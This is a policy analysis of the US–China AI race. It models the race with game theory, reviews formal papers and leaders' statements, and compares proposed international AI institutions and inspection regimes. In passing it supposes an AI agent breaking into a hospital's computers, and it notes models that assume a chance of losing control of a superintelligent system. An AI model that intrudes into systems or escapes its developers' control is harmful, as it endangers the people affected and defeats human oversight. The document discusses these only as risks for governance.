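| Dispute over terms | Both hold back on its terms | Both hold back on the other's terms | Both race | It holds back alone |

The last row leaves out racing alone, which each state ranks below an agreement on either set of terms.

Many people see the leading AI states as being in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this view but summarizes the usual argument that if we don't build advanced AI, a rival will, and that would be worse. A standards and monitoring organization suits a prisoner's dilemma if it discovers violations quickly and other states punish them. A scientific commission could convince both states of the danger, but they would still be tempted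 to cheat. A joint safety project would make caution less of a sacrifice, but a state could adopt its methods and race anyway. A benefit-sharing collaborative would help only if the benefits stopped when a state cheated, so it too would need inspectors.

In an assurance game, as in the earlier example where a single racer triggers the catastrophe, each state races only because it fears the other will. Neither state gains by cheating and both mainly need reliable information, so a milder version of the monitoring organization would be enough. Neither would need payment to cooperate, since both already prefer to. A commission could help keep both governments convinced of the danger, and each aware that the other is convinced. Regular contact between scientists in a joint safety project might build some trust.

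A dispute over terms resembles the battle of the sexes game, since both states want restraint but prefer different kinds. China could object, as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan, that a freeze at today's levels would preserve America's lead, and ask for a somewhat higher ceiling that is the same for both. Inspectors have nothing to check until the states agree on terms. A benefit-sharing collaborative could compensate whichever side gave way, but only with something that side wanted. China can build its own chatbots, so it would probably ask for advanced chips, whose export the United States restricts.

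Deadlock requires only one state that prefers a race to mutual restraint. None of the four bodies could produce restraint while that preference lasted. A commission might persuade the state that it had underestimated the danger, but the commission's reports would be no use if the state understood the danger and still preferred to race. Nuclear history suggests that the preference has to change first. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

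Companies may be in a different game from their governments. If each American company would slow down as long as the others did, a US law could solve their problem, and they would need an international body only to limit their Chinese competitors too. But a government also cares about military power, so it could be in deadlock with a rival even if its companies would welcome a common limit.

### What the formal models assume and find

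The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI system first, and each decides how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Teams take more risks when there are more of them, when each is strongly opposed to a rival winning, and when they know more about one another's capabilities. The last result suggests that openness can increase risk, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) qualifies it. Rivals who learn that they are far apart can be careful, while those who learn that they are close may cut corners. A monitoring body could therefore do harm by publishing how advanced each state's systems are, and might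 do better to report only whether each state is following the rules.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show what separates two of the readings. They assume that exactly one of two equal countries will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The winner gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. Each country can be careful or hurry, and if either hurries, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one hurries, the careful country wins with probability x, which is below 1/2. In the table, A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2.

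| Choices | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Country 1 careful, Country 2 hurries | 2.6, 7.4 | −0.4, 4.4 |
| Country 1 hurries, Country 2 careful | 7.4, 2.6 | 4.4, −0.4 |
| Both hurry | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

Hurrying alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2.4 here. If c is smaller than that, as in the middle column, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in an assurance game. But in both columns, a country that expects the other to hurry does better by hurrying too, because the other's hurrying already imposes the cost on both.

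A credible promise to share the winner's gains could also change the game. Under the formula, if the loser got 8 instead of 2, hurrying alone would raise the expected prize by only 0.6, and a shared cost of 1 would be enough to turn the dilemma into an assurance game. The prize may also be smaller than governments think because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

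Abraham and colleagues extend the model to many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive and end the game. If the shared cost is 1 and there is a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, a careful country has to earn about 0.16 more per round from ordinary AI than it would by hurrying for restraint to last. If the chance is 50 percent, the figure rises to 1.4. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when governments think AGI is near, and in practice hurrying may well bring in more money before AGI arrives.

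How much a state gains by cheating also depends on its head start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts the value of a working agreement at 1 and of a catastrophe at 0. Suppose winning is worth 2 and losing is worth nothing. A state that breaks the agreement and is then level with its rival has an even chance of winning, so any risk of catastrophe makes cheating worse than keeping the agreement. If slow detection gives the state an 80 percent chance of winning, cheating is the better choice unless the risk of catastrophe is above 37.5 percent.

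In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI. Their formulas imply that two evenly matched states, in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, will both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 times each would pause whatever the other did.

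The result changes if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. It would pause even against a racing rival once a catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, because it has little to fear. The state behind would not pause until that ratio reached about 3.6. Between those ratios, the leader holds back and the other state races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. It fits none of the four readings, because the two states rank the outcomes differently. It suggests that China, if it thinks it is behind, would need more persuading to pause than the United States.

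Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see the danger as greater. They cite the Biden administration's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the founding of government safety institutes. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the trend can reverse. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

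Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion by argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race believe, then a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers, so rational states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe would hit everyone equally and the winner takes nearly the whole prize. Each state's payoff includes the same loss from catastrophe whether it acts or waits, so the loss cancels out and even a very large one deters nobody. Which conclusion holds depends on whether one state's restraint makes the world safer. It does if the rival also slows down or the careful state wins anyway, but not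 if the rival goes ahead regardless.

### Models that allow for deadlock

The models in Abraham and colleagues and in Roussel and colleagues both rule out deadlock by assumption. In them, each side has the same chance of winning whether both race or both hold back, but racing adds danger, so both sides always prefer mutual restraint to a race. A government that wanted the benefits of AI sooner, or hoped to catch up by racing, might prefer the race.

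Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop this assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Suppose that a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 2 percent a month, its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 1 percent a month, and safety research advances at half of full speed. Each company's profits then grow by 1 percent a month if both race at full speed, and by 0.5 percent a month if both keep pace with safety research.

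If the risk of disaster is constant and below 0.5 percent a month, both companies earn more by racing, which is deadlock. Between 0.5 and 1 percent, they are in an assurance game. Above 1 percent, the leading company would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because companies then give up less growth to keep pace with it. When safety research moves at 90 percent of full speed, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2 percent. A successful joint safety project could therefore help end a deadlock, but it would have to succeed during the race, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would make American and Chinese cooperation on safety research much harder.

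In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can also keep new systems secret until release. If the delay before release is long enough, a company gains by racing in secret, even when both companies would do better by pacing themselves. Slow inspections can undermine a treaty in the same way. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models a race between two companies. Each can stop for good, but doesn't know whether the other is a fanatic who never will. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is middling, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two reasonable companies almost always stop. At middling trust, faster detection can tempt each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, unless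 detection is very fast. An agreement between two wary states might therefore work better if both had to stop on the same date.

*International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* by Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Trager (2024) compares regimes instead of modeling a race. Norms among scientists and companies work when nobody gains much by ignoring them. National standards can do more, but they weaken when countries compete by relaxing them. For powerful technology with military uses, the option with the strongest historical precedent is to ban its spread and regulate its use. This approach would address newcomers, but the nuclear version left the superpowers to settle their own competition in separate treaties. Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the Baruch Plan's idea of international control, while admitting how much sovereignty states would give up.

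### What leaders have said

A public statement is weak evidence of what a state or company wants, because states and companies with very different aims have reason to say the same thing. A state that would hold back if others did wants them to expect its restraint, and so does a state that plans to cheat. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be either kind, and expects the first kind to endorse a slowdown 90 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. An endorsement then raises the chance that the government is sincere only from 50 to 60 percent. If the government instead opens its data centers to foreign inspectors, which the first kind would do 40 percent of the time and the second 2 percent, the chance rises from 50 to 95 percent. An act is strong evidence of sincerity when it would harm a cheat much more than it would harm a sincere government.

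Fudenberg and Koh report that at Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Taken at face value, these answers rule out deadlock between the companies, since both men prefer mutual restraint to a race. They do not show whether either company, if certain that the others had stopped, would race anyway, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or stop too, as in an assurance game.

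In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for companies to "pace the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies and their profits.

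The critics' explanation and the sincere one are hard to tell apart, because a slowdown hurts a leader less than a laggard. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a clear lead would accept a joint pause even if it didn't think a catastrophe would be very bad. Either concern for safety or self-interest would therefore lead the heads of the leading American companies to support a slowdown. Their support is also not evidence about Chinese companies. The scientists' letter is better evidence of what experts believe, since few of the signatories would profit from a slowdown, but the signatories don't control the companies.

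Earlier statements have not predicted behavior well. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and over 30,000 people signed it, including Musk. The leading companies carried on, and Musk announced his own AI company four months later. He may still have been sincere, because someone in an assurance game also races when everyone else does. Racing is therefore consistent with every reading of the situation except a settled agreement.

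### What companies and governments have done

The promises that followed Amodei's essay carried somewhat more risk for the companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman promised to match this. An evaluator with real access could embarrass a company cutting corners, so the commitment will mean more once evaluators are in place and free to publish.

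Later that month Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company that planned to race would lose little by signing.

A company that stopped training alone while its rivals continued would give much stronger evidence that it was willing to accept a joint limit, because it would lose customers and staff. But a company that pauses to repair a system that has escaped its control shows that it fears that system, not that it would accept such a limit. Outsiders would also have to know what the company had stopped, since it could halt one project and move the computing power to another.

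The evidence about governments points more toward rivalry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the Trump administration argues against regulation by citing the risk of losing ground to competitors. Abraham and colleagues note that the administration's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership. American controls on chip exports are a stronger sign, because they cost American companies sales. But the controls don't show which game Washington is in. It would value its lead in both a prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, and a government in an assurance game might also impose controls if it distrusted Beijing. In 2025 the administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell some restricted chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, so it does not put the lead above everything else.

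China has said more in favor of international governance, but neither its vote for the UN panel nor its proposed cooperation organization limits what its companies may build. The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited the plan as a reason for the United States not to stop unilaterally. It is a good reason, but it is little evidence of whether China would stop if the United States did too.

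The public record thus leaves deadlock between the two governments possible, even though the heads of several American companies deny wanting a race. An offer that took effect only if the other side accepted it would be better evidence of what a government wants than further statements. Congress could pass a limit on the largest training projects that would apply once China had adopted the same limit and admitted inspectors, or China could make the same offer to the United States. A government that wanted restraint would risk little by making such an offer, since it would not be bound until its rival was, while a government that preferred the race would fear that its rival might accept.

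## Whether states will accept a body that can bind or inspect them

A limit on the largest AI training projects would do little unless the United States and China both admitted inspectors, and skeptics think neither will. They argue that powerful states reject outside control over any technology they expect to decide their rivalry. The skeptics predict that governments will instead create bodies that hold meetings and publish reports, because these require little of them. If so, matching institutions to cooperation problems would only produce designs for organizations that the states worth inspecting won't join.

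Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that the United States has no reason to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Most other governments depend on one of these two countries for the technology, so they put access ahead of strict rules. Regulators also lack the means to test models themselves. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years, less than the major private labs spend in a week. Chatham House concludes that a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis makes inaction clearly worse than coordination.

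Two of these arguments are weaker than they look. First, American law cannot restrain Chinese developers, so a government that feared a dangerous Chinese system would have reason to want a treaty. Washington's lack of interest shows that it either does not fear such a system enough or does not believe a treaty would help. Second, some ways of checking a data center, such as measuring its electricity use, would not expose China's model weights, but they are not yet reliable.

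### The American objection

The US government has said several times that it rejects global governance of AI, most often through Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios (2025) quoted him telling a UN debate in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He gave his reasons in New Delhi the following February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", and that its governance must be local because people's needs differ. Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'* reported that he also said a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the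 AI economy, and that powers created in the name of safety could serve "tyrannical control".

He repeated the position at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, saying that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He supported international dialogue as long as it did not lead to global governance. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead.

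These statements mix several objections, and each would require a different design. If Washington mainly fears abuse of power, narrow inspections that several parties must approve might reassure it. If it mainly wants to keep its lead, it might accept limits that held China back at least as much. If it rejects outside authority on principle, no design would satisfy it.

The United States rejects global governance of AI but still cooperates with other countries on the technology. In June 2026 it hosted the second summit of Pax Silica, a partnership of free-market economies that it leads. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that an American official there presented the group's AI declaration as an alternative to treating the technology mainly through restrictions. The US objection to global governance is also fairly new, and could change again. According to CSIS's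 *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, it broke with the positions of both the Biden administration and Trump's first term. But it hardened while AI systems were becoming more capable, contrary to what people who expect danger to produce cooperation would predict.

### What the designers reply

Koremenos and colleagues call the traditional view that states reject all central authority "only partly right". Most members of the European Union gave up their national currencies. The countries that produce most of the world's patents moved intellectual property disputes to the World Trade Organization, although a UN agency already covered the subject, because the WTO was better at enforcing rules. Even states that care above all about survival may trade some sovereignty for large enough gains. However, Koremenos and colleagues also expect states to view central bodies "warily"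 and the general level of centralization to stay low. Their conjectures predict when states will centralize more than usual, which may still not be much.

By the designers' argument about gains, a state will admit inspectors if it expects to gain more than it loses. Suppose an agreement to restrain AI is worth 10 to a state if it holds and nothing if it collapses, and inspectors raise its chance of holding from 20 to 80 percent. Inspection is then worth 6, so a state that expects to lose secrets worth 4 will admit inspectors. It will refuse if the secrets are worth 8, if it values the agreement at only 5 (which makes inspection worth 3), or if it thinks the inspectors would miss most violations.

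The history of inspections supports part of this account, and the skeptics can fairly say that powerful states designed a system for inspecting weaker ones. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has agreed to international inspections of its nuclear material. But the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes allow inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer.

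The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, treats its members more equally. Its 193 members include the United States, China and Russia, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Syria joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards.

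The Chemical Weapons Convention brought real gains, but it required the United States to give up little. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, and American chemical companies supported the treaty partly because its trade restrictions would have hurt them if the United States had stayed out. AI differs on both counts because governments expect it to matter more every year, and the companies that inspectors would visit have trade secrets to protect.

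The best evidence that states will accept inspection is a 1987 treaty between two rivals over weapons that both valued. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and each let the other's inspectors monitor the gates of a missile plant for 13 years. When Moscow accepted on-site inspections after resisting them for decades, Washington withdrew its demand for inspections anywhere at any time because it did not want Soviet inspectors to have that much access to American sites. Great powers can therefore accept inspection, but they bargain hard to limit it and can change their minds, as Russia did in 2023 when it suspended its part in the last nuclear arms treaty with the United States.

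### What governments have created for AI

Governments have founded or agreed to several arrangements since 2024. The funding entries in the last two rows assume each party pays its own costs.

| Arrangement | Members | Powers | Funding | Problem it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to every UN member | Discussion | The UN | Uncertainty about preferences |
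| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding states, including China and Russia | Promotes cooperation, with no announced power over members | Undefined as of June 2026 | Distribution problem |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | European and other states that ratify it | Legal duties, which members report on | Council of Europe, with contributions from outside members | Differences between national rules |
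| G7 reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | The OECD publishes their answers | The OECD and the companies | Uncertainty about companies' behavior |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Talks and warnings | Each government | Uncertainty about behavior in a crisis |
| White House Accord | Six American companies and the US government | Voluntary controls and audits | Each company | Enforcement problem among those companies |

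The Global Dialogue, where the UN's scientific panel presents its findings, covers only civilian AI. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The meeting ended with a call for an inclusive system of global governance (Xinhua, 2026, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*) but set no rules. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

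The Dialogue can still show what states want. In the written submissions, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A proposal that offered governments only inspections, and no help building capacity, would therefore start at a disadvantage. But a proposed UN fund for AI still had no budget when the Dialogue met.

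WAICO is aimed more directly at that demand. Representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and keep AI safe, fair and beneficial. The next day President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The training is useful, but 5,000 places is a small number for a group that includes countries as populous as Indonesia and Pakistan.

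*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The paper gave each arrangement one point each for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored one out of five in June, before the signing gave it founding members, when nobody had settled who would fund it or make its decisions. The paper found that WAICO was the only proposed organization that would both focus on development and admit any state, whatever its political values. Open membership suits a distribution problem (M3), but joining a body that admits everyone reveals little about a state's intentions (M2).

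The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has gone furthest toward binding law. Its AI convention requires members to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but a state is not bound until it ratifies. States can exempt national security activities and choose how to apply the principles to private companies. They report to a conference of members, which has no inspectors. Binding law was possible partly because states have little reason to cheat, since a government that neglects its own citizens' rights gains little at other members' expense.

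The G7 framework asks companies how they find and reduce the risks of their systems. Its questions are based on a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. The OECD published the first 20 reports in April 2025. Readers can compare companies and notice what they leave out, but companies are responsible for the accuracy of their own answers, so the framework reduces uncertainty about their behavior only as far as they are honest.

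The dialogue between the United States and China is the only arrangement devoted to the two leading AI states. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, both governments announced regular talks on risks and benefits, along with a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI in general, while the Chinese government called it AI.

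The planned US-China AI incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing would need to know whether it was an accident or an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, as saying that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. A warning alone would not prove that an incident was an accident, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it one. Technical records that the other side could check would be more convincing, but handing them over might reveal secrets. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said in the same article that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship can bear.

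In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were still setting up their channel for AI talks. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would make inspections easier to design, but neither government has offered to let the other see its tests.

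The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is a domestic agreement. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If every company kept its promises, none would lose business to a signatory that skipped the checks, but the accord does not cover Chinese competitors. It does bring in outside examiners, whom Washington will not accept from an international body.

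### Why the record fits both sides

None of these arrangements can inspect a state. The international network of government safety institutes can't either. Its members test models together, but it has no authority over anyone. The nearest exception is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and fine the companies. But the EU's members were already used to common regulators, and most of the leading developers are American, so European governments gave up little control over their own companies. France and Germany still worked to weaken the rules, according to Chatham House.

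This record appears to count against the theory, since C1 and C4 predict the strongest central bodies where states are most tempted to cheat and least able to detect cheating. Governments have accepted legal duties on human rights, where cheating is a minor problem, but have set up little more than a telephone line between the United States and China, the two states with the most reason to suspect each other. However, the conjectures apply only where cooperation is possible, and it may not be possible between these two states. That condition makes the theory harder to refute, but also less useful to anyone planning an inspectorate.

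The absence of AI inspectors so far is only weak evidence that states will reject them, because both the skeptics and the designers of such institutions expected it. Suppose skeptics put the chance of an AI inspectorate by now at 1 percent, and designers, who expect states to centralize slowly, put it at 10 percent. An observer who started out undecided should now favor the skeptics by only 52 to 48. If an inspectorate had appeared, the same observer should favor the designers by 91 to 9. Precedents suggest that three years of proposals is a short time. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, limited some of their missiles in 1972 using mainly satellites to check compliance, and accepted on-site inspections only in 1987.

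The skeptics have a strong case for the next few years, since neither leading government has offered to admit inspectors and one publicly rejects the idea. Their broader claim, that powerful states never accept inspection, is wrong, because American and Soviet inspectors spent 13 years outside each other's missile plants. Skeptics can reply that states accept inspection only when the gains are unusually large, but Koremenos and colleagues argue the same thing. Chatham House comes close to this view in expecting binding rules to follow a crisis. The remaining disagreement is about how dangerous AI would have to look to the two governments before they thought inspection was worth its drawbacks. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not look dangerous enough, since in the following months the two governments agreed to warn each other about incidents but not to let each other check for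 the causes.

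## Which combinations designers recommend

If Washington and Beijing accepted inspectors, each government could learn whether the other was keeping its promises. The inspectors could not settle how dangerous AI is, pay for safety research or give poorer countries a share of the benefits. The four proposed bodies divide these tasks among them. The table compares each proposal with the design the theory predicts for its problem.

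| Body | Problem | Design the theory predicts | Design proposed | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific commission | Uncertainty about the state of the world | A central body that pools research (C2), rules that are easy to change (F1), and a way for each state to block bad outcomes (V3) | Experts from many countries who assess the evidence, with a buffer between them and governments | The buffer limits governments' power to block findings, and the UN panel gives them no such power |
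| Standards and monitoring organization | Enforcement problem and uncertainty about behavior | Restricted membership (M1) and a central body that collects evidence and judges violations (C1, C4) | One organization that sets standards, helps states apply them and possibly checks compliance | Standards call for wide membership and inspection for restricted membership, but one organization would do both |
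| Benefit-sharing collaborative | Distribution problem and uncertainty about preferences | Wide membership (M3), linked issues (S2) and more say for large contributors (V2), but entry requirements where misuse is possible (M2) | A partnership of governments and companies that may admit only states in a safety regime | Entry requirements fit M2 but work against M3, and the proposal leaves voting rules open |
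| Joint safety project | Enforcement problem over paying for a public good | Wide membership, because extra members share the cost of a pure public good, and more say for those who pay most (V2) | Leading researchers with shared computing power and access to models, under restricted membership at first | The restriction would protect companies' models but leave fewer states to share the cost |

In the last three rows, the difference arises because one body faces two problems that call for different members.

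### Why one body rarely suffices

Koremenos and colleagues compare this difficulty to a policy problem that the economist Robert Mundell analyzed in 1962. Suppose a country has high unemployment and is also losing foreign currency. A lower interest rate would create jobs but drive more money abroad, and a higher one would do the reverse, so the government needs a second instrument. Mundell proposed setting interest rates to attract foreign money and using the government budget to create jobs.

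A membership rule is also a single instrument, so inspection and sharing need separate membership lists. Suppose four states have data centers large enough to break a limit on AI training, a hundred others do not, and an inspectorate can pay for 400 visits a year. If it treats all 104 states alike, each gets a visit about every three months. If it visits only the four, each gets one about every four days, and a violator has far less time to benefit before the next visit. But a sharing program with the same four members would leave out every state that needs it. The inspection list also has to grow as cheaper training gives more states the means to break the limit.

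Koremenos and colleagues describe three ways in which design features can affect one another, and add that the same relationships hold between whole institutions.

- Substitutes solve the same problem by different means. A treaty can let a government in difficulty suspend a rule by itself, or it can make the government ask a central body for relief. In AI, a government's own satellites and spies can do some of the work of inspectors.
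- Complements make each other more effective. A threat to exclude cheats works better if a central body reports which members have cheated.
- Conflicts occur when one feature defeats another, as when an enforcement problem calls for few members and a distribution problem calls for many.

Designers can leave out one of two substitutes, although they may keep both as insurance. They have good reason to link complements and to assign conflicting tasks to different bodies.

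A small group can also operate within a larger one. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of the North American Free Trade Agreement, whose planners made sure its three members' rules conformed to those of the much larger GATT. An inspection agreement among a few AI states could similarly adopt the standards of an open organization. States that joined the inspections later would then already know the rules and would have helped write them.

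### Bodies that help each other

Ho and colleagues call the scientific commission and the joint safety project "an obvious pairing". A commission could do research as well as reviews, or a project could write reviews alongside its experiments until governments came to rely on those reviews. Combining the two would help because the UN panel has no mandate for new research and a research project would have no regular channel to governments. But the combined body would have to judge its own work. The IPCC avoids this problem by doing no research. A merged body could instead ask outsiders to review any conclusion that rested on its own experiments.

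They also suggest that a benefit-sharing collaborative could take on the safety project's work. A collaborative that built its own systems would have to study their safety anyway, and with more money it could become a leading center for safety research. It would also own the models, so its researchers would not depend on companies for access. This advantage is large only if the collaborative builds systems close to the frontier, which would cost billions of dollars. If it bought access from companies instead, its researchers would face the same restrictions as everyone else. A collaborative that had promised its members a new system by a certain date would also have the same reasons as a company to cut testing short.

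In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos suggest four broader hybrids for further study. A scientific consortium would assess evidence, do research and share the results. A consensus forum would combine scientific and political discussion, perhaps with emergency response. An integrated regulator would write rules and verify compliance. A central control body would limit the spread of dangerous systems and decide who gets access to them. The last two would raise the greatest concerns about power because they combine tasks that involve judging states.

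Sharing AI and monitoring compliance complement each other, because access to AI rewards compliance only if someone can detect violations. Koremenos and colleagues describe a model by Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee in which a headquarters monitors members and denies later benefits to those who shirk. When there are many members who cannot observe one another perfectly, this arrangement sustains more cooperation than they could achieve without a headquarters. For AI, separate bodies could do the monitoring and the sharing. The inspectors would certify only whether a state was complying, so the staff distributing the technology would never see what the inspectors had seen.

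Hatz describes two proposals that link access to restraint. In Chips for Peace, which Cullen O'Keefe modeled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that did not join. Emery-Xu and colleagues would combine their nuclear-style limits on spread and use with benefit sharing, which might require less intrusive monitoring than other plans. Both proposals would be much weaker if outsiders could rent the same chips from a member's cloud company.

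### Larger packages

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, recommends a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build skills, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small UN office to coordinate the work. The panel would address gaps in knowledge, and the dialogue would let governments learn what others want. The fund and the skills network would address unequal gains from AI. None of the seven would check whether states keep their promises.

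The advisory body considered an international AI agency and chose not to recommend one at that stage. It said governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and concentrated. This was a realistic choice, since governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue within a year. But the condition for reconsidering was vague, so a government that disliked inspection could always say the risks were not yet serious enough. The advisory body could have reduced this danger by naming a trigger, such as a finding by the scientific panel that widely available models could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

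Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has recommended a more ambitious combination. In 2023 he told the *Guardian* that the world should start with something like the IPCC, then add an international center for AI safety research modeled on CERN, and perhaps one day an auditor like the IAEA. By 2025 he was describing three bodies that would work together. A research center would develop the most advanced systems as safely as possible, an inspectorate would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a UN-like body would let many countries decide how to use the results.

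The change matters because the 2025 center would work on building advanced AI as well as making it safe, and therefore needs the other two bodies. A state that raced ahead outside the center would defeat its purpose, so someone has to look for such projects. A center that succeeded would also hold enormous power, and countries with no role in the laboratory would want a say in how it used that power. A center limited to safety research could start without either body.

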